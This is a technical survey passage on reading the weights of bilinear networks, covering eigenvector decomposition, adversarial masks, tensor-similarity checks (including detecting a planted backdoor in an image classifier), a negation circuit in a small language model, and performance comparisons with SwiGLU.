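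In the same analysis, about 90% of the weight in the first two layers' tables involved the constant input, so these layers were mostly linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting images for the top eigenvectors looked like typical digits. These images are approximate because the tracing ignores the remaining interactions.

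### Noise and weight decay

How clean the eigenvectors look depends on how the network was trained. Without regularisation (measures to discourage overfitting), they put large weights on outlying pixels that are rarely active. Pearce and colleagues got much more digit-like patterns by adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. Across five networks trained with increasing noise, test accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.1% at moderate levels, then fell to 97.2% at the highest, where the noise was about three times as strong as the digit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not change the patterns. Randomly shifting the images only smoothed the overfitted patches, and it split some strokes into several eigenvectors at different positions.

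Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, changes the eigenvectors very little but removes much of the long tail of small eigenvalues. To measure this, Pearce and colleagues divide the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. By this measure, weight decay lowered the number of important eigenvectors and input noise raised it. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise lowers the rank, but the measurements in their appendix show the opposite and should take precedence. Noise makes each pattern cleaner but leaves more patterns to read, so an analyst would want to use both noise and weight decay.

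This dependence is a limitation because two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. In the workshop paper, adding noise between the layers raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the patterns even cleaner but brought accuracy back to its original level. The decomposition is still correct when the eigenvectors are messy. The unregularised network does respond to those outlying pixels, so an analyst who sees them has found overfitting without running any test images.

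### A classifier with a known answer

People are good at seeing digits in blurry pictures, so it helps to have a case where the right answer is already known. In 2023, Stephen Casper set a public challenge to work out the rule a network uses to label MNIST images. The network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles one particular image of a 1, or the photographic negative of that image, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original challenge with a combination of methods, using the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

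The original network wasn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. They found one large eigenvalue, about 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude was about −0.04. The top eigenvector matched the target image and was enough to do the task by itself. It also handles the image's negative because its dot product with the input is squared. If the pattern's positive and negative pixels roughly balance, the target and its negative give dot products of about the same size with opposite signs, so their squares are about equal.

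This is the toy classifier from the previous section that generalised badly without biases. It did so because a single term with a positive eigenvalue is a square multiplied by a positive number, which is never below zero. On its own, the term would label almost every input "true". A bias adds the negative constant needed to set a threshold.

The result is encouraging, but the task suits the method unusually well because it has only one output direction and its rule is close to a single squared dot product. The test doesn't show how the method performs when several overlapping patterns affect the same output.

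### Masks built from the weights

If the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to, it should be possible to use them to fool it. Pearce and colleagues used them to build adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the network misclassify it. They built the masks without training anything or running the network.

Adding the eigenvector for a 3 as a mask works poorly, because eigenvectors overlap and the mask could also activate the patterns for other digits. Masks were instead computed from the top ten positive eigenvectors, using a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. A mask made this way for a 3 doesn't look like a 3.

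As a control, they shuffled the pixels of each mask. The real masks reduced accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and pushed more images into the intended class, even in a network trained with noise. For a network without regularisation, they built a mask using only pixels near the border that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This mask also worked, which confirms that the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors affects the network's decisions.

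The masks are good evidence that the patterns are causal, but part of the result was guaranteed. Since the decomposition is exact, changing the input along an eigenvector has to change that eigenvector's term. The experiment also shows that a few terms are strong and specific enough to change the network's answer. It doesn't test the human descriptions of the patterns, such as "detects the top stroke of a 5".

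Pruning experiments need the same scrutiny. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) put bilinear layers into a convolutional network that plays simple video games, including one where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Each channel (each separate output) of the convolutional layers is a single product of two linear maps, like n·s, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. When they kept only two eigenvectors for each channel, the agent performed as well as before, because this pruning removed nothing. The agent could even solve mazes without its last convolutional layer, though it took more steps.

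The result from the same agent's fully connected layer is more informative, because each action there has many sizeable eigenvalues, yet keeping one eigenvector per action still preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. The cheese detector in an earlier layer shows why pairs of eigenvectors matter. Its top positive eigenvector responds to the cheese but also to other things in the maze, and its top negative eigenvector cancels only the response to those other things.

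### Where eigenvectors can mislead

The most serious objection is that all the eigenvectors for one output have to be orthogonal, while the patterns a network learns need not be. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are two strokes represented by directions 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors of this table point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The analyst sees a blend of the two strokes and a picture of their difference, and may not recognise either stroke. Both descriptions give the same table for this output, so deciding which is better takes further information, such as which strokes occur separately in real images.

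Two equally strong strokes at right angles cause a different problem. Their eigenvalues are equal, so any rotated pair of directions in the same plane is an equally valid answer. When the eigenvalues are merely close, a small change in the weights can mix the eigenvectors. The requirement that eigenvectors be orthogonal may matter less in the digit classifier, because they are orthogonal as lists of activations and their pixel images can still overlap. Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to be a greater obstacle when many eigenvalues are large. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by proving that, under idealised training, a bilinear layer learns the orthogonal parts of its target independently, but the proof doesn't help with parts that aren't orthogonal.

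Eigenvectors for different output digits come from separate decompositions and can overlap, so the same stroke may appear under several digits in slightly different forms. The analyst then has to decide whether these are one pattern or several.

An eigenvector can also represent more than one thing. Its sign is arbitrary, since v and −v give the same square, so the blue and red parts of its picture can each match a different kind of input. In the workshop paper, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 showed 1s with one slant in blue and another slant in red. The three images that most activated the first positive eigenvector were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which probably cancels this effect and keeps the network from classifying those 4s as 1s.

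Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect eigenvectors to mix unrelated patterns more often in data where only a few features are present at a time. In their example, each digit occupies one quarter of the image, so a single eigenvector could hold four unrelated patterns, one per quarter, that would hardly ever interfere with one another. Language is closer to this case than MNIST is, since any sentence uses only a tiny part of the vocabulary. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the interaction tensor itself, which would remove the requirement that the directions be at right angles.

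### Comparing networks without matching eigenvectors

Some questions, such as whether further training has changed what a network computes, can be answered without reading the patterns. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the whole symmetric tensors from before and after the further training. This avoids having to match old eigenvectors with new ones, which is unreliable when eigenvalues are nearly equal. From the weights alone, they compute a cosine similarity, weighted to reflect how well two networks' outputs agree on average over random Gaussian inputs.

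They tested it on one-layer bilinear classifiers of house numbers. In one experiment, they trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. After the removal, the part of the tensor responsible for 9 resembled its versions from before 9 was added to the training data, and was nearly orthogonal to its versions from the stages that included 9.

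In another, they planted a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled these images as 9. The trick then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary testing gave no sign of it. To compare methods, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger number means a clearer signal:

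| Comparison | Separation before and after the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole interaction tensor | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last row gives the strongest signal, but only someone who already knew about the diamond could have run that test. The tensor comparison doesn't require that knowledge, and it also points to the affected class. However, it requires a copy of the network from before the attack and doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

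## What has been read from the weights of bilinear language models?

The weights of an image classifier for digits are easy to read partly because its inputs are pixels and its outputs are the ten digits. In a language model, attention mixes information from earlier words into the MLP's input, and the inputs and outputs of a middle layer don't correspond directly to words. Researchers have dealt with this by studying a one-layer model, where every input can still be traced to a word, and by applying SAEs to the inputs and outputs of MLPs in deeper models.

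### Word patterns in a one-layer model

The one-layer model from the 2024 workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg has 22 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on TinyStories, a dataset of short stories in simple English. They left out biases and normalisation layers, so the interaction tensor links words to words without approximation.

The current word reaches the MLP directly and interacts with itself there. Adding these self-interactions to the path that bypasses the MLP shows which next words the model makes more likely after each word. After "girl", the top candidates include "named", "who" and "nodded". The MLP matters most when the next token depends on context, as it does after "pre", which could begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". Some strange word pairs also have large self-interactions, possibly because of noise or the low rank of the matrices.

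Earlier words reach the MLP through attention heads, each of which multiplies a word's activations by a fixed matrix. The weights therefore also give a fixed coefficient for every combination of an earlier word, the current word and a possible next word. In a given text, this coefficient is scaled by how much the head attends to the earlier word. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked up the coefficients for a quotation mark as the next word. In one head, 99 of the top 100 pairs were a verb of speech, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. The match is convincing because stories introduce dialogue this way. But 4,096 tokens make almost 17 million pairs for each head, and the top 100 cover only the extreme end.

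Eigenvectors summarise more of the table. For the next word "swim", the top eigenvectors at first captured grammar that applies to any verb, so Pearce, Dooms and Rigg subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, including "run" and "fly". Most of the resulting eigenvectors each responded to one recognisable kind of context. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector responded to two kinds of context, the phrase "love to", where a verb should follow, and putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit".

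Surprisingly, the strongest negative eigenvector lowers the score of "swim" when the text already contains words related to swimming. Other output words show the same pattern. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suspect that the MLP is cancelling a crude prediction that attention has already made, which leaves room for a more specific one, but they don't test this. The eigenvectors are computed without data, but they named each one by looking at the passages that activated it most, so the labels do depend on data.

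### Three deeper models

Pearce and colleagues trained three deeper bilinear transformers, two of them on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages:

| Training text | Layers | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 6 | 33 million | about 2 billion |
| FineWeb | 12 | 162 million | about 32 billion |
| FineWeb | 16 | 335 million | about 32 billion |

Before training the smallest model, the researchers cleaned the TinyStories dataset, in which about 20% of the stories were exact duplicates. They then trained SAEs of the kind described earlier on the MLP's input and output, using about 150 million tokens for each.

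### The negation circuit

Their main example is a circuit, a group of connected features that together carry out one step of the computation. It is in layer 4 of the TinyStories model and involves two output latents whose decoder directions are almost exactly opposite (cosine similarity −0.975). Both latents are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of positive next words, such as "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises those of "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them not-good and not-bad, after the phrases they help to produce. The two latents are opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE needs both because a latent's activity can't be negative.

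The names can mislead, because the not-good latent combines negation with *negative* sentiment. In one story, a mother tells Lily to stay away from a ladder because it is "not safe". The context is about danger, so without the "not", a word like "dangerous" would fit. After "not", the sentence needs a positive word, and the circuit switches to one.

Pearce and colleagues looked at the 15 largest interactions for the not-good latent. Input latents for negation have strong positive interactions with input latents for negative sentiment, but interactions within each group are weak, as in the n·s table. One latent for positive sentiment interacts with the opposite sign. (Later in the same passage, Pearce and colleagues describe the negative-sentiment group as positive. This must be a mistake, since its latents have labels such as "dangerous actions", "crashing and breaking" and "a bad turn".)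 One latent that fits less neatly is labeled "body parts", and it isn't obvious why it should help to predict "good" after "not".

The eigenvalues also match the n·s pattern, since the two largest, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Typical interactions for this latent have a standard deviation of 0.004, and a random symmetric matrix of the same width whose entries had that standard deviation would have eigenvalues no larger than about 0.18.

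To see how the two terms work together, suppose that negation and negative sentiment are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other and each midway between the two eigenvectors. Either one alone adds 0.31 through the positive eigenvector and −0.33 through the negative one, so the output is nearly zero. When both are present, their components along the negative eigenvector cancel and those along the positive one add up, giving an output of 1.24. The real latents are scattered around these idealized directions. Two directions that don't come from the SAEs also fall where expected. The difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good" lines up with the sentiment latents, and the activations for a "not" at the start of a text line up with the negation latents.

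The activity of the not-good latent predicted from only these two of the 512 eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with its real activity, or 0.76 on tokens where the latent is active. Squaring these correlations shows that the two terms can account for about 44% and 58% of the variation, respectively. So the AND is a good account of what mainly drives the latent, but much of its behaviour comes from other parts of the table. Pearce and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove the interaction and check whether the model still writes "safe" after "not".

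### Do other latents have such simple tables?

Pearce and colleagues say they "cherry-pick" this circuit, so we can't infer from it how common such circuits are. Their wider test covers the output latents of one MLP, about two thirds of the way through the network, in each of the three models. For each latent, they predicted its activity from the top few eigenvectors and computed the correlation between predicted and actual activity over the tokens where the latent was active.

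The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most latents had correlations above 0.75. For nine randomly chosen latents in the largest model, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.85. The low correlations generally came from latents that never became very active.

These numbers are high for a table with more than a hundred thousand distinct entries. But leaving out inactive tokens makes the test easier than it looks, as the n·s example shows. Its positive eigenvector alone gives a term proportional to (n + s)². When n and s are both present, each with a strength of 1 or 2, this term has a correlation of 0.99 with the true product. But it also responds to negation alone, as a sum would and an AND would not, and a test restricted to active tokens never counts that error. Pearce and colleagues reasonably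 left out inactive tokens because noise dominates there, but false alarms would also occur on those tokens. The 0.66 for the not-good latent is their only figure that includes inactive tokens.

Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a prediction that was always half the true value would score a perfect 1. The test shows that a few eigenvectors are often enough to predict when a latent will be strongly active, but nobody examined what the eigenvectors of most of these latents represent. The negation circuit is the only one in the paper with a full interpretation.

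### The effect of training the SAE for longer

The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the MLP in layer 12 of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the last, and predicted every latent from two eigenvectors:

| Relative training steps | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
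| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. By the usual convention, 1 means the model works as well as it does with the real activations, and 0 means it works no better than with the activations removed. The first and last SAEs are about equally good by both standard measures, but the mean correlation more than tripled between them.

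For the SAEs with little training, the averages combine two groups of latents, one that two eigenvectors predicted well and another that they hardly predicted at all. With more training, the distribution shifted towards high correlations and the split disappeared. How often a latent was active made little difference to how well it was predicted, so the badly predicted latents weren't simply the rarely active ones.

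The language model's weights were the same in all five rows, but the SAEs picked out different output directions, which changed the interaction matrices. Whether an interaction matrix is simple therefore depends on both the layer and the output direction. An optimistic reading is that longer training moves the latents towards directions that the layer computes in a simple way. This might happen because a half-trained encoder direction still contains some leftover randomness, which barely affects the reconstruction but spreads the interactions over many eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues don't test this.

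The usual quality measures don't show whether the correlation is still improving, so an analyst who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off might conclude that the layer's interactions were hopelessly complicated. The correlation was still rising when training ended, by 0.07 in the last doubling, so it isn't clear where it would settle. These SAEs had 16 latents per activation, compared with 4 in the main test. Even the best of them averaged a correlation of 0.59 with two eigenvectors, below the 0.65 in the main test with one. Larger dictionaries may need more training, or they may contain more latents with complicated tables.

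### Is the bilinear layer responsible?

Pearce and colleagues write that finding a similar circuit in a conventional MLP would be more difficult. That is plausible, since an AND is hard to read from a ReLU network's weights, but they didn't try it. Nobody ran the same test on a SwiGLU model of the same size with the same SAEs. Such a model has no interaction matrix to decompose, but a researcher could fit a quadratic function to each output latent and see how many eigenvectors the fit needs. If two eigenvectors were usually enough there too, the simplicity would come from language or from SAEs, and the bilinear layer would only make it easier to find.

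The comparison matters because the output directions in these deeper models come from SAEs, and the results above show that much can depend on how long those SAEs were trained. Pearce and colleagues conclude that reading weights is viable even for large language models, but their largest model has 335 million parameters, and they measured correlations in it without interpreting any circuit.

### Work since then

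Later studies have added few interpreted circuits. In August 2026, the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* still used the work of Pearce and colleagues as its example of circuits found in an MLP's interaction tensor.

In the main newer experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tracked how a model changes during training. They made attention bilinear as well, by replacing the usual softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. They trained a two-layer model of this kind on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and saved it at 101 points. They compared all the saved versions using the same tensor similarity that had exposed the backdoor in the house-number classifier.

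Comparing the weights entry by entry, or the outputs on real text, separated only the earliest versions from the rest, but the tensor comparison showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions between them. This fits a separate finding that the match between the model's predictions and the statistics of short word sequences kept changing through most of training. An analyst could use the transitions to decide which versions to study, but the similarity score doesn't show what the model learned at each transition. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments detect changes more convincingly than they trace them to particular components. Specialists in these architectures can't yet fully interpret even a bilinear language model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

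## What performance does a bilinear network give up?

Reading interactions from a model's weights requires training the model with bilinear layers or converting an existing model to use them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that if the resulting models performed much worse, there would be no incentive to use them at scale, but they think the models would still be worth having as test beds for interpretability.

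Most comparisons use the language model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A model whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's typically gives the correct token a probability about 1% smaller.

### The first comparison

Shazeer's 2020 tests used a transformer with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, each 768 wide. Every version had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of computation. Shazeer trained each one on about 34 billion tokens to fill in missing pieces of web text, then trained it further on a mixture of the language-understanding tests GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD (questions about short passages).

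| MLP | Loss | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| Gate with sigmoid (GLU) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| Gate with ReLU (ReGLU) | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

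GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Going from the plain ReLU layer to SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041, and going to the bilinear layer lowered it by 0.029, about 70% as much. The bilinear layer also beat the original GLU, so removing the sigmoid helped. Most of the benefit of gating in this experiment seems to come from multiplying the outputs of two linear maps.

The success of bilinear MLPs shows that a network can do without a separate activation function. It doesn't support the much stronger claim that an MLP barely needs to be nonlinear, because a bilinear layer is still nonlinear, since it multiplies its inputs together. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) comes close to the stronger claim when it cites the good performance of bilinear MLPs to help explain why a linear approximation captures most of what an ordinary MLP computes.

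The remaining gap to SwiGLU, 0.012, is small but probably real. Shazeer trained only one model of each kind for the full length, but also trained four of each for an eighth as long. The average gap in those short runs was 0.016, nearly three times its standard error.

The test scores are less clear. The bilinear model scored 0.57 points below SwiGLU on GLUE and 0.75 below on SuperGLUE, but 0.40 above on SQuAD. Raffel and colleagues, who designed the original model, found that such scores have standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4 points across repeated runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, so none of the three gaps is convincing on its own.

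### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared the same kinds of layer in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They did this in two ways, first giving each model the same number of passes through the data and then giving each the same training time:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
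| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When both models were trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model's loss was 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, and SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in about 6% fewer epochs. When both were trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost vanished. Pearce and colleagues conclude that a bilinear layer has little disadvantage when data is plentiful. They say the results held at every size they tried, but they don't list the sizes or the losses.

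The second row deserves less weight than the first. For the two models to perform equally, each training step must have taken about 6% longer with SwiGLU. Swish adds very little arithmetic, since for each token one of these MLPs does about 3.1 million multiplications in its three matrices and computes Swish only 2,048 times. Much of the extra time probably goes into moving numbers in and out of the processor's memory. Software can avoid this by combining several operations into one step, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this might change their result.

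The saving should also shrink in larger models, because the matrix work grows with the square of the width, while the number of Swish computations grows only in proportion to it. Abohwo and Mosen timed single gated layers of several widths, and their measurements fit this. These are the times for a forward and backward pass with a batch of 2,048:

| Width | SwiGLU | Bilinear | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
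| 256 | 0.56 ms | 0.51 ms | 9% |
| 512 | 1.43 ms | 1.34 ms | 6% |
| 1,024 | 5.13 ms | 5.03 ms | 2% |
| 2,048 | 16.98 ms | 16.68 ms | 2% |

Pearce and colleagues' model is 512 wide. At the widths of large language models, a bilinear layer would save almost no time per step, so needing 6% more training data would mean needing close to 6% more compute.

### Changing attention as well

So far only the MLP has changed. Following interactions through a whole transformer also requires replacing softmax attention, usually with bilinear attention, which multiplies two linear attention patterns. This replacement reduces performance too.

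In January 2026, Logan Riggs, who worked on tensor similarity, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs then compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention required slightly more batches, and the model with both changes needed about 4% more than the standard model with SwiGLU and softmax attention.

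The interaction matrix of a single MLP doesn't depend on the model's attention type, so an analyst who only wants to read MLPs can keep softmax attention and avoid most of that 4%.

The 4% figure is uncertain. Bilinear attention needs twice as many query and key matrices, which gave the models that used it about 10% more parameters. Those models also ran more slowly, because softmax attention has highly optimised software and Riggs hadn't written an equivalent for bilinear attention. The 4% is measured in batches, so it doesn't include this slowdown. Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, which doesn't fit the tensor framework, so even the model with both changes wasn't completely polynomial.

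On very long texts, bilinear attention could instead be faster than softmax attention. The computation for softmax attention grows with the square of the text's length. Bilinear attention allows the same sums to be done in a different order, so that computation grows only in proportion to length, but with the cube of the width of each attention head. By Riggs's formula, the new order takes less computation once the text has more tokens than the square of the head width, which is about 16,000 tokens for a head width of 128. (Riggs gives 1,600, which must be a slip, since 128² is 16,384.) Riggs derived this advantage but didn't measure it in training.

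More worryingly, the bilinear variants were much worse at the smaller scale of GPT-2 small. The experiments used training code that other people had tuned heavily for GPT-2 small with softmax attention, which gives softmax an unfair advantage at that size. Riggs therefore doesn't conclude that the bilinear variants catch up as models grow.

Riggs also tried differential attention, a published design that is supposed to need about 36% fewer tokens, and it did about 100% worse than the standard model. Riggs suspects poor settings, a problem of scale or a bug. If an established method can do that badly in this setup, a 4% difference could easily come from the settings too. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. A later, more cautious estimate is that the bilinear variants are 90% as efficient as a normal transformer.

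### Converting a trained model

If conversion worked well, nobody would have to train a large bilinear model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried it using the adjustable form of Swish, t · sigmoid(βt). They lowered β gradually from 1 (SwiGLU) to 0 (bilinear) while the model went on training, so that its weights could adapt. The effect on a gate depends on its input:

| Input to the gate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
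|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −3 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 |
| 6 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 3 |

For large positive inputs, the gate falls to half its old value, which doubling the output weights can correct. Negative inputs are harder to correct for. At β = 1, an input of −6 nearly switches the hidden unit off, but at β = 0 it produces a gate as strong as an input of 6 does, with the opposite sign. A converted network therefore loses a simple way to switch off a hidden unit over a wide range of inputs, and has to learn another during training.

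Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 400 million tokens from FineWeb, using a single GPU. They lowered β linearly to zero over the first 120 million tokens and left the remaining 280 million for recovery. FineWeb differs from TinyLlama's original training data, and that difference alone could change the loss, so they gave a control copy the same extra training without changing β.

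The converted model finished with a loss about 0.05 higher than the control's, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 5% smaller. This gap is three to four times those that Shazeer and Pearce and colleagues found when training from scratch, though the models and texts were different. However, the researchers who converted the model tried only one schedule, and the extra training amounted to only about 0.013% of the original 3 trillion tokens. The gap was still closing when they stopped. They expect a better schedule and longer training to reduce it further, which seems likely, but they don't estimate by how much.

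Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss, with no scores on other tests and no eigenvectors or circuits, so it isn't known whether a converted layer is as easy to read as one that was bilinear from the start. An interaction matrix taken from the converted TinyLlama is exact for that model, but it explains the original only if both models compute their features in the same way, and the extra training could have changed this. Conversion is therefore more convincing as a low-compute way to produce a readable model for people to use than as a way to study a SwiGLU model already in use.

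### Putting a nonlinearity back

Abohwo and Mosen looked for a compromise. In September 2025 they proposed a gate called Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), which is meant to perform as well as SwiGLU while keeping eigenvectors like those of a bilinear layer. Their concern is that squares are very small for small inputs and very large for large ones, which makes training less stable. SQS therefore holds back the large values. In the version they used, it is

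SQS(t) = (t − c · sgn(t)) / (1 + λ|t|)

where sgn(t) is 1 when t is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01. The constant c makes little difference. The denominator does most of the work, since it turns an input of 2 into about 1 and an input of 10 into about 1.7, and keeps the gate between −2 and 2 however large the input becomes.

They compared five gated layers on digits, clothing and TinyStories. These are the results at the end of training, with the two image datasets averaged over five runs:

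| Gate | MNIST loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1305 | 97.70% | 0.5322 | 84.22% | 1.9021 |
| GELU | 0.0680 | 97.89% | 0.3599 | 86.81% | 1.9061 |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | 0.0728 | 97.80% | 0.3605 | 86.77% | 1.9042 |
| None (bilinear) | 0.1431 | 97.80% | 0.5672 | 84.61% | 1.9065 |
| SQS | 0.0834 | 97.85% | 0.3890 | 86.16% | 1.9020 |

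In Abohwo and Mosen's table, GELU and SwiGLU both ended with a lower loss on MNIST than SQS. They write in one passage that SQS had the lowest loss of all the activation functions, but the table should take precedence, and their next paragraph gives the figures for GELU and SQS correctly. SQS still clearly improved on the bilinear layer, with 42% less loss on MNIST.

The clothing results are the worst reported for a bilinear layer, with accuracy about two percentage points below SwiGLU's. But the ReLU gate did slightly worse than the bilinear layer, so the lack of an activation function can't fully explain the gap. On digits, the bilinear layer had almost twice SwiGLU's loss but the same accuracy. A classifier can have a higher loss because its confidence is less well calibrated, even if it makes no more errors.

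The TinyStories results show very little. All five losses lie within 0.0045 of one another, and unlike the image results, they aren't averages over several runs. The models were tiny, with four layers of width 128, and their sample stories are barely coherent. Abohwo and Mosen give the training length as 3 epochs in the main text but 20 in their list of settings. Their perplexities don't match their losses either. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the loss, which would be 6.70 for SQS, but they report 7.63. Computing perplexity for each batch and then averaging might explain the difference, but these data aren't reliable enough to support a ranking that depends on the third decimal place.

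SQS also gives up the main attraction of a bilinear layer. Leaving out c, a hidden unit now computes

(w·x)(v·x) / (1 + 0.5|v·x|)

The numerator is the bilinear unit, which a fixed table describes exactly. The denominator varies with the input, from 1.1 when v·x is 0.2 to 6 when v·x is 10. It also differs between hidden units on the same token, so, unlike normalisation, it can change which interactions matter most. Eigenvectors computed from W, V and P therefore describe a simplified layer that the network doesn't use.

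The simplified description may still be useful, since the top eigenvectors of an SQS layer closely resemble those of a bilinear one. But Abohwo and Mosen don't show how well a few eigenvectors predict the SQS layer's output, which is the test that matters here. They also don't repeat the eigenvector analysis for SwiGLU. Its hidden units are bilinear units multiplied by a sigmoid, which they could ignore just as they ignore SQS's denominator. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the resemblance is due to SQS.

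### Larger models

The largest language models trained from scratch with bilinear layers still seem to be Riggs's, at about 500 million parameters. TinyLlama is about twice that size, but it was bilinear only for the last part of a short fine-tuning run. SwiGLU, by contrast, has long been used in large models.

Nobody has published scaling laws for bilinear models either. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of models of increasing size, used to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train as a test. To compare bilinear and SwiGLU models fairly, someone would have to train both at several sizes and tune the settings of each separately. Riggs would like someone to do this but thinks interpreting the models should come first. Riggs also guesses that only four or five people work on such models full time.

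A small gap at 500 million parameters could grow. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. Squared ReLU is related to the bilinear layer because a bilinear unit with two identical branches computes (v·x)², and squared ReLU gives the same value when v·x is positive and zero when it is negative. In models of up to 30 billion parameters, SwiGLU's lead grew with the amount of computation, reaching 1% of the training loss.

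*Training nGPT* estimates that a 1% reduction in loss could be equivalent to a 20–25% speedup in training. SwiGLU was up to 5% slower per step, which leaves it a net advantage of 15–20%. In the TinyStories comparison by Pearce and colleagues, a gap of 1.2% was equivalent to only about 6% of the data. The two experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that a similar gap would take more training to close late in a long run, because loss falls more and more slowly as training continues.

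None of this shows that bilinear layers would fall behind in the same way. A bilinear layer normally has two different branches, which squared ReLU lacks, and those branches may be what helps SwiGLU at scale. Theory can't settle the question yet. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* describes why gated layers succeed as still poorly understood. Riggs doubts that anyone would use bilinear models as frontier models if they scaled far worse, by something like 50%, though they might still be worth using for narrow tasks that need high reliability.

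There is even less evidence about what bilinear models can do beyond predicting text. Shazeer's scores from 2020 appear to be the only ones for a bilinear transformer on standard language tests, and they come from models trained further on those same tests. We can infer little from them about whether such a model can write code, solve a multi-step problem or pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Two models with the same loss can differ in these abilities, so a bilinear model could still be worse at them despite a near-equal loss.

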